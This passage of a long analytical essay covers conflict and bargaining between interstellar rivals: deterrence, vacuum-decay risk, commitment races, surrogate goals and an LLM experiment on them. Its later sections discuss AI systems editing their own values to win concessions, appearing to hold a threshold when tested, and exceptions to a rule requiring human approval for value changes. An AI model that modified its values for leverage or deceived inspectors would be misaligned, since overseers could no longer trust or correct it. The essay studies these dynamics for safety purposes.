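A planet might still deter attack by keeping a hidden fleet in deep space that listens for a regular signal and sets off for revenge if the signal stops. But the fleet would have to know whom to punish. After a nuclear explosion, investigators can compare the fallout with samples from each country's weapons. A rock from the victim's own Kuiper Belt would carry no such evidence, and an attacker could also frame a third party by using a rock from its system. Suppose A would gain 0.2 by destroying B and lose 1 if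 the fleet retaliated. The fleet deters A only if A thinks it has more than a one in five chance of being identified. Identifying the attacker is easier when B has one rival than when it has a thousand.

The philosopher Torres reached a similar conclusion starting from politics. Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that people without a government fight over resources, out of fear, and for reputation. According to the blog post *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), Torres thinks nobody could create a government able to keep the peace between the stars. Settlers in different places would evolve into different species that struggled to understand one another, messages would take too long for common institutions to work, and weapons able to destroy whole worlds or galaxies would make deterrence unreliable. Torres therefore considers any delay in colonising space desirable, and wrote in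 Nautilus that spreading out could make humanity's annihilation more likely.

The blog post replies that isolation should reduce conflict, because people 200 light years apart who want nothing from each other have little reason to fight. Cirkovic adds that technology would make people on Earth more diverse even if nobody left, and that rivals on one planet can attack each other far more easily. He also doubts that weapons could destroy a galaxy. Pulling all the Milky Way's stars apart would take at least tens of millions of years and about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 stars like the Sun.

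Cirkovic is less persuasive when he argues that the successors of biological humans would probably be much more peaceful because aggression comes from natural selection. In Fearon's and Powell's models, rational parties fight even without an aggressive instinct when they expect to gain by it or cannot rely on a deal. But Torres is also too quick to infer a danger of war from the absence of a government. If an attacker would lose more than it gained by conquest, neighbours can stay at peace without a government. Torres's argument is strongest for weapons that an owner could use within its own territory to destroy all other territories.

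### Weapons that would destroy every share

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the futurist Anders Sandberg says that the best protection against bad luck is probably to have several civilisations, so that if one collapses, the others can resettle its part of space. Resettlement does not protect against a disaster that spreads from one territory to all the others.

Jordan Stone, a space researcher, lists such disasters in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*. The table gives Stone's guesses for several of them.

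| Danger | Chance that it is physically possible | Chance that it would then end a galactic civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% |
| Changes to the basic constants of physics | 10% | 100% |

Strange matter is a hypothetical form of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. Self-replicating machines could build lasers at one star after another and destroy every civilisation they found.

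Stone argued that no defence could hold against machines that studied it and redesigned themselves to beat it, but admitted that most people who had discussed the question disagreed. But the machines would need material and energy, which the defenders would already control in a settled galaxy. Stone has since leaned towards thinking that defence has the advantage. The machines look most dangerous if someone releases them in empty territory, where they can multiply unopposed.

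When any one owner can destroy everything, the risk grows with the number of owners. If each independently has a one in a million chance of ever doing so, the total risk is about two in a million with two owners and 63 per cent with a million. Stone concludes that over enough time and enough star systems, disaster becomes almost certain.

That conclusion depends on the owners acting independently. If they all ran AI systems with the same reliable prohibition, adding more owners would add little risk. A commenter on Stone's essay argues that people will almost certainly build superintelligent AI before they settle other stars, and that it could prevent such disasters wherever they went. Stone thinks the first ships might leave before such AI exists, and wants a system of government that travels with the first settlers, sees every dangerous activity and cannot be overthrown, which Stone says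 comes close to describing God. Such a government would require a singleton of some kind, which rivals might have chosen partition to avoid.

### Could someone trigger vacuum decay?

Vacuum decay is the hardest of these dangers to defend against. A vacuum is the state that fields settle into when no particles are present. Our vacuum may be stable only against small disturbances, like a ball in a hollow partway down a hill. If a large enough bubble of a lower-energy state formed, it would expand at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Smaller bubbles would collapse because creating their surface takes more energy than their interior releases.

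*Destroying the universe* (2026) estimates about a 25 per cent chance that an advanced civilisation could do this deliberately, a figure that combines two possibilities.

| Possible source of instability | Chance that it exists | Chance that someone could then exploit it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Higgs field | 70% | About 15% | About 10% |
| Quantum gravity | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Either | | | About 25% |

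The Higgs field gives many particles their mass. The Standard Model, the leading theory of particle physics, suggests that this field has a lower-energy state than its current one. *Destroying the universe* estimates a 90 per cent chance that the true values of the measured quantities imply this, and an 80 per cent chance that the theory remains reliable enough at the enormous energies involved. Together these give a roughly 70 per cent chance that the lower-energy state exists.

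Creating the bubble would take less energy than a kettle uses in a second, but that energy would be difficult to arrange. A civilisation would have to bring a huge number of Higgs particles together in a tiny region, moving inward in step as a single wave. Ordinary collisions create particles that fly off separately, and producing more of them would bury the wave in debris. Making matter denser doesn't work either, because particles become heavier as the field rises, which pushes the field back down. *Destroying the universe* puts the chance that someone could create the right wave at 10 per cent.

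Tiny black holes might also start the decay. Physicists disagree about this, and the essay gives it a 20 per cent chance. If they can, it gives a 30 per cent chance that a civilisation could make suitable ones. With existing methods, a machine that could accelerate particles to the necessary energy would be almost as long as the radius of the Milky Way. But Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe* suggests that an advanced civilisation might fit one inside the Oort cloud, the shell of comets around the solar system. Even in such a machine, the particles would nearly always miss each other.

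The larger part of the estimate, 16 per cent, is also less certain. Many theories of quantum gravity allow a large number of possible vacuums, so ours is unlikely to be the lowest-energy one. But nobody knows what would make our vacuum decay, and the 20 per cent chance that someone could trigger it is admittedly a guess.

Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, asked 20 physicists similar questions. On average they gave a 45.6 per cent chance that the vacuum could decay and, if it could, an 18.8 per cent chance that unlimited technology could reliably trigger the decay. Multiplying the averages gives about 9 per cent, roughly a third of the 2026 estimate. The physicists were sharply divided on the second question, with eleven answering zero and five answering between 90 and 100 per cent. Only 20 of the 105 researchers invited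 took part, and some refused because they feared the media would use the results to attack existing experiments.

Four of those who answered zero said that if anything could trigger decay, it would already have happened somewhere in the universe. That is good evidence that present-day colliders are safe, since cosmic rays have struck the Earth with about 50 times the collision energy of the largest collider. It is weaker evidence about deliberate engineering, because vast numbers of particles do not naturally form a perfectly timed wave. Those who gave high answers assumed that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do anything that physics allows, which is also doubtful, because some arrangements may be physically possible but too delicate for anyone to produce. An estimate of 25 per cent therefore seems high, but the answers do not justify treating the chance as zero.

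If decay is possible, and B would trigger it and destroy everything rather than lose a war, A gains nothing by defeating B and has a much stronger reason to settle. But an owner could also trigger decay by mistake, or because it wanted to end all life, and no border would protect the others. Rivals that divided the universe might still need a common ban on certain experiments and some way to enforce it inside one another's territory. An accelerator thousands of light years long would be hard to hide, but a neighbour in Andromeda would see its construction 2.5 million years late.

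### When expansion closes the border

The expansion of the universe will eventually make attacks between most territories impossible, and this will happen sooner for territories that are farther apart. Under the standard model of cosmology, two galaxies that are now 10 billion light years apart will be safe from new attacks from each other in about 8 billion years. This will take about 50 billion years for galaxies 1 billion light years apart, and about 130 billion years for groups of galaxies only 10 million light years apart. The last figure is close to the date Ord gives for the final separations.

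Gravity holds the Milky Way and Andromeda in the same group, so the expansion of the universe will never separate them. Separate owners of the two galaxies would have to rely on their own defences for as long as both survived. Two rivals could avoid this by assigning each group of galaxies entirely to one side. They would then have to guard their borders for a very long but limited time, so they would not face Powell's problem of devoting resources to deterrence indefinitely.

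Distance also limits how much vacuum decay can destroy. *Destroying the universe* calculates what would happen if some settlers triggered it as they spread outwards. If the settlers moved at practically the speed of light, those at the frontier would survive, because a bubble of decay that started behind them could never catch up. If they moved noticeably more slowly and decay began soon after they settled each galaxy, the bubbles would overtake them and destroy almost everything they had colonised. Settlers in galaxies too far apart for light ever to cross between them would be safe from any decay the others triggered.

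### Why the first division would matter more

If galaxies are easy to defend, whoever settles one will probably keep it. Wiblin concludes that a land grab lasting a few million years could decide who owns the universe's resources for the rest of time. If conquest were easy, arriving first would matter less, because a stronger rival could take the galaxy later.

This gives rivals a reason to waste resources on speed. A ship travelling to Andromeda at 99 per cent of the speed of light would arrive about 26,000 years before one travelling at 98 per cent. It would need about 50 per cent more energy per kilogram, but it could leave 20,000 years later and still arrive first. It could then spend thousands of years fortifying star systems before its rival arrived, though it could not fortify the whole galaxy, which is more than 100,000 light years across. The two settlements might then fight for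 the rest while both were still vulnerable. An agreement on who goes where would save the resources spent on the race and prevent these early wars.

Such an agreement would also be the last chance to settle how each side uses its territory. In the earlier example, each side regarded what the other would do with its galaxies as a catastrophe, and both could gain from limits on those uses. Once both sides have strong defences, neither can force the other to accept such limits. A side that cares most about stopping its rival's plans therefore has a reason to fight before the division becomes permanent.

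That fight would happen in the solar system, where defence is weakest, and it would destroy only a tiny part of the prize. This leaves very little room for a deal between parties with resource-linear values that care about little except the galaxies. If a war at home would use up a thousandth of everything the winner could eventually own, the width of the bargaining range is only a thousandth of the prize. If A thinks it has a 0.6 chance of winning, the two sides can then agree only if B puts its own chance at no more than about 0.401. If a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, B's estimate could be as high as 0.65. Parties with logarithmic values could tolerate much more disagreement about their chances of winning.

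## Can an agent gain by making a stake indivisible?

So far, each party's values have stayed the same while it bargained, but a party might get a better deal by changing them. If A came to regard anything less than 60 per cent of the galaxies as worthless, B might have to concede 60 per cent to avoid a war. An AI system might be able to edit its values directly. People cannot easily choose what to want, although they sometimes talk themselves into positions they can't abandon.

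### How people make a stake indivisible

Leaders can make territory indivisible by how they justify their claims to it, as Stacie Goddard argues in *Uncommon Ground* (2006), which discusses Jerusalem, Ireland, Kosovo and Kashmir. They choose arguments to help them in negotiations, but these arguments appeal to some groups and alienate others. If a leader claims a valley because it protects the capital, the other side could keep the valley and offer protection in some other form. But if the leader claims the valley as the nation's birthright, supporters will see any concession as treason, and the other side can't accept the claim without denying its own. Goddard thinks leaders usually reach this deadlock unintentionally.

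In Palestine in the 1930s, Arab leaders insisted on an independent state in the whole country. A British commission under Earl Peel concluded in 1937 that neither Arabs nor Jews could have everything they wanted, and recommended partition on the grounds that getting part of what they wanted was better than getting nothing. The Arab leaders rejected the plan. Such cases don't prove that absolute claims caused the deadlock, because leaders may make these claims when their supporters already hold absolute views.

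Religious belief can make a place indivisible even when no one is acting strategically. Ron Hassner argues that believers treat a sacred place as a single whole with clear boundaries and no substitute. In *What Is Sacred Space*, Hassner (2021) includes a photograph of a stone circle in Wyoming where Native Americans worship, and where a Christian visitor had provocatively left a Bible inside the ring. Breger (2021) describes a similar attitude in Jerusalem, where many people on both sides think that anyone without absolute control of a holy place has nothing. Some believe that the place loses its sacredness if an outsider even sets foot there.

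But this attitude is not universal. Hayden (2018), in *Competitive Sharing of Supposedly Indivisible Sacred Spaces*, objects that Hindus and Muslims in India, and Muslims and Christians in former Ottoman lands, have often shared sacred places. Hassner's other claim, that disputes become more difficult to resolve over time, doesn't depend on religion. For example, a government that builds towns on disputed land would later have to evict its own citizens to hand the land over.

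Being unable to concede can be an advantage. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a house that is worth $20,000 to one buyer and no more than $10,000 to anyone else. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Paying even $16,001 would cost him over $21,000, so he would rather lose the house. If the seller knows this, she does best to accept $16,000. But if she has made a similar bet that she won't accept less than $18,000, they may be unable to agree on any price.

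### An agent that edits its own values

Suppose A and B are evenly matched and a war would destroy a fifth of the prize. Each can expect 0.4 of the prize from fighting, so both prefer a split to war if A's share is between 0.4 and 0.6, and they would normally split the prize equally. A then edits its values so that any share above a threshold just below 0.6 is a complete success and anything less is worthless. B would do better to concede that share, because it would keep slightly more than the 0.4 it expects from fighting. A has gained by its original values, since its share has risen from 0.5 to almost 0.6.

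If A set the threshold at 0.7, B would be left with 0.3 and would rather fight, so A would average only 0.4. A would also end up in a war if it misjudged what B expected from fighting. For example, if B thought its own chance of winning was 0.55, it would expect 0.44 from fighting and would refuse to let A have more than 0.56.

If both adopt a threshold of 0.6, no division can satisfy both. A war would leave the winner with 0.8, which is still above the threshold, so each sees war as an even chance of complete success. A coin toss for the whole prize offers the same chance, so the destruction no longer deters either side. Powell's proof assumes that destroying part of the prize makes war worse than a lottery by the parties' own values, and that assumption fails here.

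The coin toss becomes better than war again if war does other harm. If each side also expected to lose lives and cities it valued at 0.05, war would be worth 0.45 and the toss 0.5. The toss would also be better if war destroyed more of the prize. If war destroyed half of it, even the winner would get less than 0.6, so neither side would have any reason to fight.

The example also assumes that A and B don't care how far their shares exceed the threshold. If they valued shares above 0.6 in proportion to their size, war would be worth 0.4 and the toss 0.5, as before the edit.

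### Why both sides might do it

Suppose A and B must each decide whether to adopt a threshold of 0.58 without knowing the other's choice. The table gives their average shares because they would use these to judge the results under their original values.

| | B keeps its values | B adopts the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its values | A 0.50, B 0.50 | A 0.42, B 0.58 |
| A adopts the threshold | A 0.58, B 0.42 | A 0.40, B 0.40 (war) |

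A does better to adopt the threshold unless it thinks B is more than 80 per cent likely to do the same. If each adopted it with a probability of 80 per cent, they would fight 64 per cent of the time and average 0.436 each. Both would do better if neither could edit its values. With a threshold of 0.55, each would adopt it with a probability of 50 per cent, and they would fight only 25 per cent of the time and average 0.475 each.

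Economists have found a similar pattern in models of evolution. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) showed that in almost every game, an agent gains from having some distorted view of its own payoffs, because other agents respond to the distortion. An agent with a small bias loses very little directly, since its choices stay close to the best ones, but it can gain much more from how others respond. Suppose an agent with a bias of size x gains 0.2x from the way others treat it and loses x² through worse choices. With a bias of 0.1, it gains 0.02 and loses 0.01, but with a bias of 0.3, it gains 0.06 and loses 0.09.

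*The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining* (Heifetz and Segev, 2004) applies this reasoning to negotiation. In its model, successful attitudes spread, and for an important class of bargaining rules the population ends up moderately tough. Heifetz and Segev suggest this could help explain why people tend to demand more for something they own than they would pay to get it. *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (2017) extends the idea to war and finds that irrational toughness brings better bargains but more wasteful conflict.

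These results support a modest bias more than an extreme one. An agent that regards 57 per cent of the universe as worthless has changed its values drastically, and the change could hurt it after the negotiation. Suppose A wins 0.58 and then loses some of it in an accident, leaving 0.55. Its new values would lead it to gamble all of that for a 1 per cent chance of getting back to 0.58, which would be a terrible bet by its original values.

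### What the tactic requires

An edit can influence B only if B knows about it before making its own decision. Poulsen (2003), in *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, found that evolution eliminated players committed to rejecting low offers in the ultimatum game when the proposer couldn't directly see that commitment. Tough behaviour survived in another game where both players made demands, and it could waste almost the whole prize.

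B must also believe that the edit is real. A government can say it would rather fight than accept 57 per cent, but a bluffing government could say the same. Letting B inspect a copy of A would not yet prove that the edit is real, because nobody can reliably read a system's goals, and a system that knew B was testing it could behave as if it had the threshold.

Finally, the edit must be hard to undo. If A could restore a copy of its old self when B refused to concede, B would refuse. A would therefore have to show that no copy existed, or that no copy could regain control. A then couldn't reverse the edit if it had misjudged how much B would concede.

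### Racing to commit first

The need to commit first could lead to a race. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who choose actions entirely by their consequences want to make commitments as soon as possible, and can cause disasters by making them too soon. Such an agent ignores how its options came about. If A has already bound itself to demand 0.58, B concedes because 0.42 is better than 0.40, even though A created that choice on purpose. Both sides therefore want to commit first. Kokotajlo suggests that this may make it dangerous to let advanced AI systems modify themselves.

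In a model of AI bargaining from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Anthony DiGiovanni treats a change of values as one kind of commitment. The model divides bargaining into two periods. In the first, each agent can restrict its future behaviour, gather information, or prepare. The second begins once each agent knows which program, or full set of bargaining rules, the other has committed to. If their demands are then incompatible, each does what it said it would do.

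Agents can clash even if every commitment eventually becomes visible. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, imagines two AI systems that can each make a successor demand 60 per cent of a resource. If verifying this commitment takes longer than making it, both may lock in 60 per cent before either learns what the other has done.

B could avoid a clash by checking A's commitment before making its own. But in *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni explains why a capable agent might choose not to look. A could program itself to demand more from any rival that looked first, because a rival that looks is probably planning to adapt. Suppose looking would leave B with 0.42. If B demands half without looking, it gets 0.5 when A's demand is compatible and averages 0.4 when they fight. B therefore does better not to look if it thinks the chance of compatible demands is above 20 per cent.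 If war destroyed half the prize, B would average only 0.25 from fighting and the threshold would rise to 68 per cent, so B would have much more reason to look.

A program that lowers its demand whenever it detects a clash has the same weakness, because A could demand more from it. DiGiovanni also doubts that advanced agents would avoid clashes just by reasoning alike. Even if they shared a theory of rational choice, they could interpret evidence about each other differently, and they might learn little from past dealings about how a negotiation with much higher stakes would go.

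A commenter on DiGiovanni's model suggests a rule to limit the damage when demands overlap slightly. Each side would destroy anything the other took beyond the share its own demand left over, plus half a point for every point by which it ended up short of that demand. If both demanded 51 per cent, each would end up with 47, but if both demanded 60 per cent, each would get only 20, half of what they could expect from war in the example. The rule also doesn't help an agent that has made every share below its threshold worthless. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* makes a related proposal, but its author later found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and now hopes only that the method would keep small overlaps from becoming disasters.

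### Refusing to reward the edit

B could instead announce in advance that it will bargain with A as if A had never edited its values, offering half and fighting if A refuses. If A believed this, editing would lower its average share from 0.5 to 0.4, so it would leave its values alone. B wouldn't have to hold to that offer every time. With a threshold of 0.58, A loses by editing if it thinks there is more than about a 44 per cent chance that B will hold to it.

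The policy works only if A learns of it before making the edit. Once A has edited itself, refusing lowers B's payoff by 0.02 and no longer prevents anything. B therefore has to commit early, which could draw it into the race too. If A had already adopted the threshold because it expected B to give in, B's policy would lead directly to war.

A could also accuse B of doing the same thing, since B has bound itself to reject a deal it would otherwise prefer to war. Two equally strong sides may both accept that half was the starting point, but unequal sides may disagree about what A would have received without the edit, and each could believe it was only resisting the other's trick.

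A and B could avoid this argument if each promised not to change its own values as long as the other kept the same promise. Both would gain, because each would get half the prize instead of an average of 0.436. Each would need to verify that the other hadn't already changed and wasn't building a successor with a threshold. They might also agree on a delay before any commitment became binding, so that they had time to withdraw incompatible commitments. But somebody would have to enforce the delay, and each side might wait for the other to withdraw first.

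### Making a failed negotiation less harmful

Other proposals aim to limit the damage if negotiations fail. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that someone gives an AI agent so that threats will target something harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann introduced the term in 2017.

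Suppose Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob could make his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting what she wants. If the agent refuses and she carries out that threat, Bob loses nothing.

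Alice has to believe that the agent cares about the burned money. She also needs a reason to switch threats, which Bob can provide by making his agent respond slightly more strongly to the new one. DiGiovanni adds that Bob may have to adopt the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments. Otherwise, someone who no longer fears the threats would set Bob's demands, and might set them too high.

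Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. Oesterheld and Conitzer developed the concept in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* for people who negotiate through representatives. These people don't have to know how their representatives would have bargained or agree on what would be fair.

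Another example is a simulated war. A and B bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they simulate the war and honour the result. DiGiovanni compares this with single combat between champions, and with counting coup, a practice in which warriors on the American Plains won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him. If A and B both demanded 0.58, a simulated war at even odds would raise their average shares from 0.40 to 0.50. The loser would still have to give up the prize, so A and B would need some way to bind the loser to the result, as with a lottery.

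But agents that have already changed their own values may see no benefit in a simulation. An agent that values 0.8 as much as 1 has the same even chance of success in a real war as in a simulated one. So the two sides would have to agree to the simulation before changing their values, or have other losses from war that they wanted to avoid.

Expecting a simulation could also encourage the edits. If a clash does no damage, A averages 0.5 by adopting the threshold when B has adopted it and 0.42 by not adopting it, so A gains from being tough whatever B does. If B then refuses to take part in the simulation, they fight a real war that they might have avoided. DiGiovanni therefore considers two safeguards. Under the first, A makes the same demand whether or not B takes part. Under the second, which is stricter, A demands only what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that B would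 not take part. An agent that always demands 60 per cent, but would have demanded only 50 if it hadn't expected a simulation, meets the first condition and fails the second.

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, summarise a 2024 result that gives agents their own reasons to use such methods. If the agents are transparent enough to each other, they can adopt strategies that leave each at least as well off as if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. This could prevent disasters worse than surrender, such as the use of a doomsday device, but would not necessarily prevent a war that each side preferred to surrendering. The result also assumes that agents commit independently, do not expect others to bargain more harshly with them for taking part, and can verify how others would have behaved in different circumstances.

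Developers could rule out these methods by accident. DiGiovanni gives the example of a company that forbids its AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot reach any humans. However, the rule would also prevent a system from making a stake indivisible, so the exception would have to be narrow enough to exclude a threshold of 58 per cent.

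### A test with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could adopt the goal of preventing money from being burned. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless its owner pays for a directory listing. They wanted models to give in to both threats equally often.

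The researchers tried three main methods on models from 2023 and 2024. The simplest was to explain surrogate goals in the prompt. Another was to fine-tune the model (train it further) on examples of the desired responses. The third used separate prompts to detect a threat to burn money, translate it into the ordinary threat, and answer the translation. The last prompt didn't mention surrogate goals, so the model answering it couldn't take the original threat less seriously for being harmless.

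Fine-tuning matched the two responses best, the three-step method was close behind, and the simple prompt was far worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning.

These results show that developers can give a model a surrogate goal fairly precisely in simple cases. It remains unknown whether the goal would deflect real threats, because nobody tested whether a threatener would believe in it or switch to burning money. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real target might also fight back or bring in a third party. The researchers also had to write special instructions to get sensible behaviour. Without those instructions, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as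 to ordinary ones, and some models seemed inclined never to give in.

### Can a rival tell, and should it care?

B could check whether A manufactured its preference by asking for dated copies of A's earlier versions and records of its training. If the threshold appeared only after the dispute began, A probably adopted it to get a better deal. The size of the threshold might also be evidence. In the example, B would concede up to 0.6, so a threshold of 0.58, just under that limit, looks suspicious. If war destroyed only a tenth of the prize, B would concede up to 0.55, and a manufactured threshold would probably be just below that. There is no reason to expect a preference that A had always held to change with B's limit.

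Watching how A behaves would be less useful. A test might show that A would risk everything to get from 0.55 to 0.58, but this would only rule out a bluff, because an agent that has edited its values behaves like one that always had them. A's developers could also hide the threshold's origin by building it in from the start, so that no earlier version lacked it. B would then have to investigate why the developers chose it. Even the developers might not know why A has the threshold, since a system can pick up a refusal to compromise from human writing.

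On Kokotajlo's definition, an agent that cares only about consequences ignores where A's preference came from. Whatever its origin, A will fight rather than accept less than 0.58, and B does slightly better by conceding. But B's decision may also affect what others do. If later rivals are watching, B will lose 0.08 to each one that copies A's edit, but it loses only 0.02 by refusing A. Refusing is therefore worthwhile if it prevents more than 0.25 such edits on average.

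This argument holds only if A, or someone like A, anticipated how B would respond. If A acquired its threshold by accident, refusing to concede would not have prevented it, and a war would destroy a fifth of the prize for very little gain. B should therefore put more weight on whether conceding would encourage further edits than on whether the preference is artificial. A surrogate goal is just as artificial as A's threshold, but Alice has no reason to resist it, because it doesn't reduce her chance of getting what she wants.
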